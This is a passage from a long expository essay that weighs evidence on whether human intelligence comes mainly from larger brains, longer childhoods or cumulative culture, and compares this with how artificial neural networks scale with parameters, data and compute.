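Evolution also couldn't pass on most of what that computation might have taught. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, worked out how much information it would take to specify a human brain's wiring. With 10^11 neurons, naming the target of one synapse takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. For 10^14 synapses, that comes to 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, or 6 × 10^9 bits in total. It is therefore about 600,000 times too small, even if every letter described brain wiring. (Zador says at least six orders of magnitude, which is slightly more than his own figures give.)

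Babies can inherit rules for connecting neurons, but not anything like a trained network's weights. These rules can produce complex behavior that an animal doesn't have to learn. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador argues that inherited wiring also speeds up learning, as when rats are born with a tendency to form mental maps and then learn each new place. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, imitated this inheritance by using a small network to generate the connections of a much larger one. The larger network could perform some tasks well without any training of its own.

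Zador describes two nested loops: evolution improves the wiring rules in the outer loop, and each animal learns in the inner one. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as supervised learning. On this view, comparing a training run with a childhood puts the network at a disadvantage, because evolution has already shaped the child's brain.

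But chimpanzees have benefited from nearly all of the same evolution. The 35 million single-letter differences between human and chimpanzee DNA amount to at most 9 megabytes of information. Evolution can help explain why children and young chimpanzees both learn from fewer examples than a neural network does. It can explain why children learn so much more than chimpanzees only if a few of those differences greatly improved how humans learn.

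Zador accepts much of the scaled-up primate brain idea. He sees no sign that human brains use any fundamentally new principle that mouse brains lack, and he thinks the step from mouse to human may be small. But he questions whether artificial networks resemble the mouse brain. In 2019 he doubted that scaling them up would match even simple animals, and wrote that they couldn't approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning. Language models have since gone far beyond a four-year-old at both without an animal's inherited wiring. Enough text and compute can evidently replace much of what that wiring does for children.

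### Helpless infants and clever parents

A long childhood could also have driven the growth of the human brain without being useful for learning. Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, propose a feedback loop. Babies with large brains have to be born early to fit through the birth canal, which makes them helpless. Helpless babies need intelligent parents, who have large brains, so their babies have to be born even earlier.

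Their model gives each animal an adult head radius R (in centimetres), a birth age T (in months after conception) and an intelligence I. The head grows along a curve:

head radius at age x = R × e^(−37.1 × e^(−0.42x))

The chance of surviving birth falls as the head's radius at birth passes 5.48 centimetres. The chance of surviving childhood is

e^(−0.4 × M/I)

where M is the number of months from birth until the head reaches 99 per cent of its adult size, and I is the parent's intelligence. Doubling the parent's intelligence has the same effect as halving the time to maturity. If we set intelligence equal to the head's adult radius, as Piantadosi and Kidd do when they map survival, these equations give the following chances.

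| Adult head radius | Birth age | Survives birth | Survives childhood | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 cm | 9 months | 98% | 37% | 36% |
| 4.2 cm | 12 months | 90% | 49% | 44% |
| 8.4 cm | 9 months | 87% | 60% | 52% |
| 8.4 cm | 12 months | 24% | 70% | 17% |

Animals with large heads do much better if they are born earlier, and larger heads are an advantage among early-born animals. Animals with small heads do better if they are born later, when a larger head is a disadvantage. Piantadosi and Kidd simulated populations of 1,000 over 100 generations. Populations that began with large brains and early births tended to evolve even larger brains and earlier births, while late-born populations tended towards smaller brains and even later births. Animals that lay eggs can't enter this loop, because the skull can form after laying. Piantadosi and Kidd offer this as the reason human-level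 intelligence arose in a mammal.

Infants in this model learn nothing. Their immaturity is only a danger that parents must manage, and the head reaches 99 per cent of its adult size about 20 months after conception, whatever that size is. If the model is right, a long period of helplessness could evolve alongside a large brain even if it didn't help the child learn. Shulman then couldn't use the length of that period to measure how much training people need.

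To test the model, Piantadosi and Kidd used age at weaning as a measure of helplessness and compared it with scores from Deaner's analysis of primate intelligence. Across 23 genera (groups of closely related species), those that weaned later had higher scores, even after they accounted for how the genera are related. Once they included weaning age, brain volume no longer predicted the scores. This is only weak evidence against the importance of brain size, because weaning age and brain volume are closely correlated and 23 genera are too few to separate their effects reliably.

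Later weaning could equally mean more time to learn, which is Shulman's explanation. The analysis also left out humans. Hunter-gatherers usually wean their children at two or three, while chimpanzees nurse for four or five years, so by this measure humans would be less helpless than chimpanzees.

The primatologist Sarah Hrdy told Nautilus that a baby's survival probably depends less on its mother's intelligence than on help from her female relatives. In Scientific American's *Does a Newborn's Helplessness Hold the Key to Human Smarts?*, the anthropologist Wenda Trevathan said the model oversimplifies how parents' intelligence affects survival. Piantadosi and Kidd accept that the model is only part of the explanation and say it shows that such a loop is possible.

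The premise that human babies are born unusually early has since become doubtful. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* notes that an older theory had human babies born a full year early, while newer approaches give lower figures, such as seven months based on the share of adult brain size present at birth. That share is about a quarter in humans and 40 per cent in chimpanzees. Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*, compared 140 mammal species and found that the human share is low mainly because the adult brain is so large. The newborn's brain isn't unusually small, and pregnancy hasn't become shorter. To be born at the same stage of brain development as other great apes, a human baby would need a pregnancy of 10.7 months, less than two months longer than the actual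 one.

### More training or a different curriculum?

If babies aren't born especially early, their helplessness needs another explanation. Cusack and colleagues suggest that infants are pre-training, as neural networks do when they learn general patterns from unlabelled data before adapting quickly to particular tasks. They argue that a baby similarly spends months learning the patterns in sights and sounds before connecting them to words and actions. Brain scans show that a newborn's main connections and networks already resemble an adult's, and *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* reports that the part of the cortex that recognises objects already distinguishes many kinds of things. A baby uses about 270,000 kilocalories in its first year, or some 310 kilowatt-hours, while training a large model takes thousands of times more energy, according to Cusack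 and colleagues.

Other psychologists think that comparing infancy to pre-training makes babies seem too passive. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, reply that newborns already act to get results, for example by seeking eye contact. Between two and five months, babies begin making sounds specifically to get adults to respond. If infants needed a long period of passive pre-training, those who walk early should learn other things less well, but they tend to develop language earlier. Zettersten and colleagues suggest that long immaturity is for learning from other people. A network trained on stored text can't influence or interrupt the people who wrote it.

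A longer training run also doesn't explain why children learn more slowly than monkeys at first. Larger networks usually learn more from the same amount of data, so a child should be ahead of a monkey of the same age. But Jessica Cantlon told Nautilus that a one-year-old monkey does as well as a three-year-old child on tasks like picking the cup with more food. Children end up far ahead, so the human brain appears to trade early speed for later ability.

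Slow-maturing synapses may be part of that trade. In 2011 Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues found that neurons in a child's prefrontal cortex have two to three times as many spines as an adult's. Spines are the small bumps that receive most of a neuron's incoming signals, and the brain goes on removing them until about the age of thirty. The human-only gene SRGAP2C slows the maturation of synapses, as the experiments on mice showed. In 2024 Baptiste Libé-Philippot and colleagues transplanted human neurons into mice and found that reducing the gene's activity made the neurons' synapses mature faster.

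However, not every part of development has slowed. Gómez-Robles and colleagues report that synapses seem to reach their peak density at a similar time in humans and chimpanzees. The clearer difference is in myelin, which speeds up signals and keeps them synchronised. Humans add it for longer. The team studied 215 events in brain development and found that only 13 moved from before birth to after it during human evolution. Almost all of these were the start of myelination in some part of the brain. Experience affects how myelin grows, so adding it later gives a child's surroundings more influence over the final wiring.

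A rough equivalent in AI is the learning rate, which sets how much each example can change a network's weights. Developers usually reduce it gradually during training. Extra data would teach the network very little once the rate had fallen almost to zero, so a longer run needs a slower decline. Delayed maturation may similarly keep a brain adjustable for long enough to benefit from the additional years.

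The order of experience may matter as well. Shulman points out that people don't learn by opening library books at random pages, and schools teach easier things first. A baby's blurry eyesight may also help by directing attention to large shapes, which are useful for recognising faces. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* reports that artificial networks recognised objects and judged depth better when their training began with images that followed the development of infant vision than when they were trained in the ordinary way. Young chimpanzees also start with blurry vision, so this result doesn't show that the sequence made humans more intelligent than apes.

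A long childhood is therefore both more training and a different kind of training, and the difference in kind probably matters more. AI developers routinely increase training by much more than a factor of two, and doubling the time would achieve little in a brain that had already become hard to change. Slower development let older children, who have more language and better memories, keep learning while their brains were still easy to change. But some of the delay is just the time a large brain takes to grow, so Cannell's factors of three and two may not be separate advantages.

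## How much of human ability comes from culture?

Children grow up among people who already know how to count, cook and talk. Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that build up over generations, beyond what any one person could invent. If cumulative culture accounts for most human ability, the step from ape to human is poor evidence of what a bigger brain achieves by itself.

### The cultural account

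The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people are smart because they have culture, not the other way round, and that culture supplies methods of thinking as well as tools and techniques (quoted in Bownds, 2022, *Humans don’t have culture because we’re smart*).

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, object to "Great Brain" theories, which credit invention to the power of individual brains, and they count Herculano-Houzel's work among these theories. They point out that several people independently invented calculus, the radio and the telephone, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already circulating. They accept that our ancestors gained many neurons, by their figure about 56 billion in two million years, but they think the extra neurons were for learning from and teaching other people, not for solving problems alone.

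Henrich's favourite evidence is that European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia often couldn't find food or make clothes in places where local people had lived comfortably for thousands of years (*What Makes Humans Smart?*, Harvard Magazine). Both groups had human brains, so the difference must have come from what they had learned. This shows that a human brain isn't enough on its own, but it doesn't show that the brain contributes little, since a chimpanzee living among the Inuit wouldn't learn to build a kayak.

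The psychologist Michael Tomasello gives more weight to inherited social skills. He thinks humans evolved special abilities for communicating, learning from others and understanding their intentions, and that children use these to acquire their other abilities. If he is right, very young children should be well ahead of apes at social tasks before they are ahead at physical ones.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

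*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 on the same 16 tasks. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a solution, understanding hints about where a reward was and following someone's gaze.

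| Average score (per cent correct) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same margin on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results support the cultural account but not the general-intelligence one.

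The averages hide some large differences, though. Children and chimpanzees tied on causality only because of a single trial with a stick, in which 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded and 23 per cent of the children. On the other three causality tasks the children led by 80 per cent to 63. The real difference was probably larger, because participants could guess. Someone who knows the answer on a share k of the trials and guesses between two options on the rest will score

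k + (1 − k)/2

which halves any difference in knowledge. Guessing could earn points on 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. The social result also depends heavily on one measure. Leaving out social learning, which consisted of three trials, cuts the children's lead over chimpanzees from 38 points to 20. That is still a clear lead, but the contrast between the two kinds of task is less sharp than it first looks.

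Herrmann and colleagues recognised part of this problem and suggested that humans might instead have a special ability to understand hidden causes, such as other people's thoughts.

The children's age also complicates the comparison. Cantlon and Piantadosi, who explain human intelligence by greater information capacity, think apes can do almost anything that children under three can. So their theory allows for a tie on physical tasks at two and a half, though it doesn't explain why the children did better on social ones. But a child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. If extra neurons improved every ability at once, the children should have been ahead on space and quantities too.

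The tasks may have been too easy to reveal such an advantage. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* found that apes did no better overall than monkeys on the same tests, in either general intelligence or social ability. The monkeys included baboons, which have fewer than half as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. The paper treats this as evidence against the idea that larger brains must be more intelligent. But Seed and Tomasello (2010) note that all primates do well on basic tests of tracking objects. If the tests can't detect a difference in ability between baboons and chimpanzees, they may also miss one between chimpanzees and toddlers.

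Other critics thought the tests were unfair to apes. De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) objected that the apes had to learn from a member of another species, while the children learned from their own. Apes do copy other apes they know, and people they have bonded with. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists comparisons in which only the apes sat in cages, and the apes and children also differed in age and preparation. According to Haun (2016), Herrmann's study put barriers in front of both the apes and the children, but it had no ape demonstrators.

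Tomasello and Call (2008) reply that experimenters have controlled for most of these problems. Still, Tomasello (2018) acknowledges that later research has softened his earlier conclusion that children imitate actions while chimpanzees only reproduce results. Unfamiliar demonstrators may explain part of the gap between 86 and 10 per cent, but probably not most of it. Toddlers seem unusually good at learning from people, but the study is much weaker evidence that humans have no general advantage.

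### Apes in human families

One way to test whether culture alone explains human ability is to raise an ape in a human home and see how much more like a person it becomes. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son, Donald. Over nine months Gua learned to respond to many spoken requests but never said a word, and Donald began to copy her food calls.

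Two other psychologists, Keith and Catherine Hayes, later spent years trying to teach a chimpanzee called Viki to speak, and she learned to say about four words. Apes have poor control over their voices, so researchers tried sign language instead. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace's team taught a chimpanzee called Nim about 125 signs. The average length of his utterances stayed below two signs, and films showed that he was often copying what his teacher had just signed. The bonobo that learned a keyboard of symbols understood far more than it produced, but its utterances hardly got longer either.

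A human upbringing does help apes. Tomasello and Call cite evidence that apes raised by people have more cognitive skills than other apes. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that infant chimpanzees in an enriched nursery developed better social skills than those in a standard one, and that adults who had been deprived in their first two years were slower to adapt when a rule changed. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, a 2026 paper, warns against treating the performance of deprived or traumatised apes as the upper limit of what apes can do. That warning may also apply to Herrmann's results, because many sanctuary apes are orphans.

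But no ape so far has learned anything close to a child's language, however it was raised, so culture evidently needs a brain that can use it. The ape-rearing experiments can't show what apes lack, which could be neurons, certain connections, or an interest in copying people.

Some deaf children are the opposite case, because they grow up around a language they can't hear. In the late 1970s, new schools in Nicaragua brought many such children together. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, but the children developed a sign language, and younger pupils made its grammar more systematic. So human children can create some of the culture they lack, at least in a group.

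### What happened in Tasmania?

Rising seas separated Tasmania from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that the Tasmanians then gradually lost some of their most useful skills. One site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools and fish bones eventually disappeared from the archaeological record. By Henrich's count, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools when Europeans arrived, and they had no fishhooks, nets, boomerangs or sewn winter clothing. He wrote that mainland Australians had nearly all the Tasmanian tools and hundreds more.

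Henrich assumes that people everywhere have the same mental abilities, so he explains the losses by the number of people who could learn from one another. In his model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α. Copies also vary, by an amount that depends on β, so a few learners surpass the expert through luck or experiment. The average skill changes in each generation by

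Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The number 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the distribution of copies. The more people try, the better the best copy is likely to be, and the next generation learns from that one. The skill improves only if

N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

Hard skills have a large α compared with β, so they need more learners. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 learners. The table compares 800 learners with 4,000 for two hypothetical skills.

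| Skill | α/β | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 6 | 227 | +2.9β | +1.3β |
| Harder | 8 | 1,674 | +0.9β | −0.7β |

The smaller population keeps improving the easier skill while losing the harder one. This matches Henrich's description of Tasmania, where stone tools got slightly better as other technologies disappeared. Because of the logarithm, each doubling adds the same 0.69β, whether the population grows by a hundred people or a million.

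*The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) disputes most of the evidence. The "hundreds" of mainland tools came from a rough guess that combined several tribes. When researchers counted tools for getting food in the same way for each group, the Tasmanians had 11, and four other Aboriginal groups had between 11 and 16. The Tasmanians' tools had 15 parts in total, while the others' had between 14 and 63. Henrich could reply that the two groups with counts closest to the Tasmanians', the Tiwi and the people of Groote Eylandt, also lived on islands, but five groups are too few to establish a pattern.

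Bone points are also a poor example of a difficult skill. People made them by breaking a bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians who gave them up went on making bark canoes and woven baskets. The fish bones might have come from the stomachs of seals, and some historical records suggest that Tasmanians did eat fish. If they did stop fishing, they may have had little reason to continue, since they had plenty of seals and shellfish.

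Henrich's best answer to explanations of this kind is a comparison with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. It is colder than Tasmania, and its people also hunted seals, but they had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. They were also more numerous than the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. This makes it less likely that Tasmania's climate explains its simple tools, but it doesn't show that bone points are hard to make.

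Wider tests have given mixed results. Collard and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with other explanations of how complex a people's technology was. Both studies of farmers and herders supported population size. None of the six studies of hunter-gatherers did, and most of them supported environmental explanations instead, especially the risk of running out of food. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that a census doesn't measure how many people share ideas, because hunter-gatherers often learn from neighbouring groups. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups build up and retain more skill. They left Tasmania for a separate paper, calling it only one case among many, which seems right. The number of learners probably matters, but Tasmania is weak evidence for it.

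### Continents and the long wait

The economist Kremer (1993) applied similar reasoning to whole continents. After the ice age, rising seas left four inhabited regions with almost no contact for some 10,000 years. If more people produce more inventions, larger regions should have advanced further.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
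| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer judged that the regions' technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their land area. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so the chance of a match by luck is 1 in 24. But he relied on the same disputed account of Tasmania, and his model underestimates the Americas more than sixfold. The regions also differed in other ways, including which plants and animals people could domesticate.

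The long delay before rapid progress is firmer evidence. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* puts the origin of anatomically modern humans about 200,000 years ago and the first farms and cities within the last 10,000. Kremer used population as a rough guide to technology, since better methods feed more people. His growth rates imply that the population's doubling time was more than 95,000 years before 10,000 BC, about 1,900 years from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and about 950 years from the year 1 to 1600. Brains didn't grow over this period, so something else must explain the acceleration.

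Culture that builds on itself is a good candidate explanation, but not the only one. The unstable climate of the ice age may have made farming impractical. Population size doesn't explain the timing of every advance. Collard and colleagues cite genetic estimates suggesting that a burst of art and new tools reached Europe when its population was close to a historic low.

The delay matters for the analogy with AI because humans had full-sized brains for thousands of generations while making almost no visible progress. This doesn't mean that brain size was unimportant, since chimpanzees had at least as long and never built cities.

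### Why nobody can divide the credit

Brains and culture probably drove each other's growth. As knowledge accumulated, individuals who could learn more of it were more likely to survive, so larger brains became more worthwhile. People with larger brains could then hold and pass on more knowledge. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe computer models in which brain size, length of childhood and the stock of useful knowledge increase together in this way.

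Culture could also have helped supply the energy the brain needs. Henrich told Harvard Magazine that humans have small stomachs and short colons because cooking does part of the work of digestion. If cooked food provided more usable energy, humans could more easily have obtained the extra 360 kilocalories a day that Herculano-Houzel estimates our additional neurons need.

This feedback makes it misleading to ask what percentage of human ability comes from brain size and what percentage from accumulated knowledge. Suppose that ability is the two multiplied together. To use invented numbers, an ape with 1 unit of each has an ability of 1, and a human with 3 units of brain and 100 of knowledge has an ability of 300. There is no single correct way to divide that 300 between brain and knowledge.

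| Which grows first? | Gain from the brain | Gain from knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, then knowledge | 2 | 297 |
| Knowledge, then brain | 200 | 99 |

The brain's share of the credit is less than 1 per cent in one case and two-thirds in the other, although the final human is the same in both. In reality, the brain and knowledge both grew in small steps, and nobody knows the right units for knowledge or whether the two really multiply. The evidence does show that each is of limited use without the other. Gua, a chimpanzee, was surrounded by human culture but lacked a human brain. People 100,000 years ago had brains like ours but much less knowledge.

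Defenders of the cultural account disagree about its timing. Henrich believes culture has shaped human genes for more than a million years. Herrmann and colleagues thought the crucial social skills had probably not yet evolved in *Homo erectus*, because its brain grew quickly in childhood, as a chimpanzee's does, and its groups left few signs of distinct cultures. But *Homo erectus* already had a brain more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's. If Herrmann's team is right, cumulative culture can't have caused the first doubling, and the brute force story could explain more. On Henrich's view, even the early growth may have depended on what individuals could learn from each other.

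### What a language model inherits

One could conclude that culture makes the analogy with AI fail. A network that developers only make larger would then be like a clever ape with nobody to learn from, and human success would be no reason to expect much from it.

That objection applies to some kinds of AI, but language models learn from a written record of human culture. They don't have to invent number words, algebra or the scientific method, because these are in the training text. A very small language model is more like Gua, surrounded by knowledge that it can't absorb. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 70 million parameters would typically give the correct next token a probability of 6.6 per cent, even after training on unlimited text. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach 15 per cent. So scale still matters when culture is plentiful, partly because a larger learner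 can take in more of what others have worked out.

The effects of size and data are easier to separate in neural networks than the effects of brain size and culture are in human evolution. The scaling formula adds a penalty for limited network size to a penalty for limited data, so it separates their contributions, at least to prediction error. But networks trained on text inherit only part of human culture, because people learn many skills by watching an expert and trying for themselves while someone corrects them, and text doesn't fully record that process.

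Cultural inheritance also raises the question of whether a model can go beyond the people it learned from. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They argue that it is wrong to see the models as intelligent agents in the making. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a language model similarly condenses a vast body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, calls the models a new form of information retrieval.

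Farrell and colleagues conclude that scaling won't turn these models into agents. Humans and other animals test their beliefs against the world, revise them and form new goals, while the models generate text from patterns in what people have written. Culture needs both imitation and innovation, because without innovation there would be nothing worth imitating. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 follow-up, calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

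The comparison with print and markets is useful, but it doesn't establish a limit on what the models can do. People also pass on other people's ideas, and nobody infers from this that they can't have new ones. The argument depends on the models being unable to test what they produce, which is no longer generally true. Developers now train language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and let them run programs and see the results. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle find things out.

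Early experiments suggested that models were better at imitation than at innovation. In 2024 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik asked children, adults and several language models to choose an object for a job when the usual tool was missing. For instance, someone without a compass could draw a circle by tracing the round base of a teapot. Children aged three to seven did better than most of the models. But the study tested only particular models, and later ones have made discoveries that no one had made before.

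In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. It works rather like Henrich's imaginary population. A language model proposes many variations on a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. Most variations are worse than the original, but one model can replace a whole population of learners if it produces a few better ones and the test reliably identifies them.

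People can then learn from what the machines discover. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professional players of the board game Go made from 1950 to 2021. The quality of the players' decisions had changed little for decades, but after the program AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016, it rose and players began to try more new moves.

Models can also make a culture poorer. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each model trains on the previous model's text, rare material disappears first and the output eventually degenerates. This resembles how small populations lose difficult skills as each generation copies the last imperfectly. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents the problem.

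A similar loss can happen among the people who use the models. In an experiment Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, writers who received story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that innovation depends on different people trying different approaches, and that a population can settle on an inferior solution if its members are too closely connected. If millions of people consult the same few models, each person may become more capable while the group tries fewer ideas.

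## Do artificial networks scale in the way the argument needs?

Written culture gives language models plenty to learn from. The analogy holds only if larger networks also become more capable by learning from it, as larger primate brains supposedly became more capable by having more neurons. To check this, we have to decide which quantities in a network correspond to which in a brain, then look at what happened when developers made networks larger.

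### Parameters and synapses

Each neuron in the human cortex has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the cortex has between 16 and 160 trillion. That is about 90 to 900 times as many as GPT-3 had parameters.

The cerebellum has four-fifths of the brain's neurons but at most about a tenth of its synapses. Most of its 69 billion neurons are granule cells, which receive only about five connections each. Even if we add its 15 million or so Purkinje cells, which can have 100,000 synapses each, the total is under two trillion.

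If one parameter were equivalent to a fixed number of synapses, the ratio of parameters to synapses should be roughly the same for models that rival people at different tasks. The ratio seems to vary among some well-known models from 2022. The table uses rough estimates of how much of the cortex each task occupies, and assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron.

| Task | Share of the cortex | Synapses | Model from 2022 | Parameters | Synapses per parameter |
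|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 6% | 1 trillion | PaLM (text) | 540 billion | 2 |
| Hearing | 7% | 1.1 trillion | Whisper (transcribes speech) | 1.55 billion | 700 |
| Vision | 30% | 4.8 trillion | Stable Diffusion (draws pictures) | 0.9 billion | 5,000 |

In 2022, the language row alone could have suggested that networks were within a factor of two of human size, but the other rows suggest that networks of that size should have been far more capable than humans. The tasks aren't well matched, because the visual cortex has to follow a moving world and help guide the hands, while Stable Diffusion only has to produce still pictures. Any such comparison has this problem, since no network does exactly the job of one brain area. Assuming 10,000 synapses per neuron would multiply every ratio by ten and leave them just as far apart.

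Part of the difference comes from how networks reuse their parameters. An image network usually applies the same small set of weights to every part of a picture, and a transformer applies the same weights to every token. A brain can't copy a synapse from one place to another, so it presumably needs separate connections for the left and right sides of the visual field.

### One unit is not one neuron

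An artificial unit adds up its weighted inputs, but a neuron's inputs arrive at different times and at different places on its branches, and where they arrive affects whether it fires. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict when a detailed computer model of a large rat neuron would fire, and needed five to eight layers to do it. The simulated neuron had NMDA receptors, which let nearby inputs on a branch strengthen one another. When the researchers removed these receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

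The experiment undermines any argument based on equating each neuron with one artificial unit, as Sutskever's argument about ten-layer networks seems to be. But it doesn't show that a neuron is equivalent to a whole network. Predicting exactly when a cell will fire may take details that have no effect on what the animal learns, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more computation than the calculator's sums.

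Comparing total compute avoids having to match parts of a brain to parts of a network. Cotra put a human childhood and early adulthood at about 10^24 operations, and Cannell put a human's total learning at 10^25. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. By these estimates, developers had passed both human figures by 2023. GPT-4 stored more facts than any person, but it couldn't have done most office jobs.

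The brain may do more computation than Cannell and Cotra thought. In 2020 the researcher Joseph Carlsmith considered estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Over 10^9 seconds, the highest gives 10^26 operations, which Grok 4 also exceeded. The simplest version of the compute argument therefore looks wrong, since it says that a network catches up with people once it has had a human lifetime's worth of operations. Networks must get less from each operation than brains do, because of either their data or the way they learn.

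### Are primates like transformers?

Believer, the advocate of scaling in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, claims that primate brains scale better than rodent brains, just as transformers scale better than older networks. The main older design for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A transformer can directly use any earlier token in its context, the text it is processing.

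In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, with contexts of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a context as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. The transformers were evidently better at using information from further back.

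Within the transformer family, by contrast, shape hardly mattered. A model with six very wide layers reached a loss within 3 per cent of that of a model with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. This fits the idea that once developers have a good design, size matters more than the details.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later trained small LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and worked out how much compute each design needed to reach a given loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, improvements made to the transformer since 2017, such as better ways of marking each token's position, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

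Kaplan's comparison, in error per parameter, is closer to ability per neuron, while the primate advantage is in neurons per gram. These are separate factors:

ability per gram = neurons per gram × ability per neuron

A primate could pack in its neurons more tightly than a rodent and get no more out of each one.

Brains and artificial networks remain similar in one way, since in both a design that looks only slightly better when small can end up far ahead. By the neuronal rules, a primate brain that becomes ten times heavier has about 8.9 times as many neurons, and a rodent brain about 4.4 times as many. Each tenfold increase in mass therefore doubles the primate's advantage in neuron count. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with scale.

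But the two designs save different resources. Herculano-Houzel found that a neuron uses about the same amount of energy in rodents and primates, so the primate design saves weight and space but not energy. The transformer saves compute, which is most of what a developer pays for.

A better test of Believer's claim would compare a rodent and a primate with about the same number of neurons. A capybara has 1.6 billion in a 75-gram brain, and an owl monkey has about 1.5 billion in a 16-gram brain. If the primate architecture gets more from each neuron, as a transformer gets more from each parameter, the monkey should be clearly more intelligent. If the two are equally intelligent, the primate advantage is only that more neurons fit in a brain of a given size. Designing a fair test would be difficult, though, because the monkey has hands and the capybara has hooflike toes.

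### Lower error and greater ability

Even the transformer's curve measures prediction error, while the scaling hypothesis is about general capability. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers usually fit scaling laws while holding the architecture and training data fixed. We therefore can't use these formulas to predict what happens when developers change either one, as they constantly do.

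A network's error at predicting text is only loosely connected to its ability. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to guess the next token in passages from the web, and the people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3 that could barely hold a conversation. Networks passed people at this task long ago, so matching a person's prediction error doesn't make a network as capable as a person.

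Patel's Skeptic uses the same fact to argue against scaling in the Dwarkesh Podcast debate. Believer points out that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Skeptic replies that nobody cares about next-token prediction for its own sake, and that the tests on which larger models did better mostly measure memory. One of them asks who was president when Bill Clinton was born. On a test that required models to fix real problems in software projects, GPT-4 solved 1.7 per cent of the problems and Claude 2 solved 4.8 per cent.

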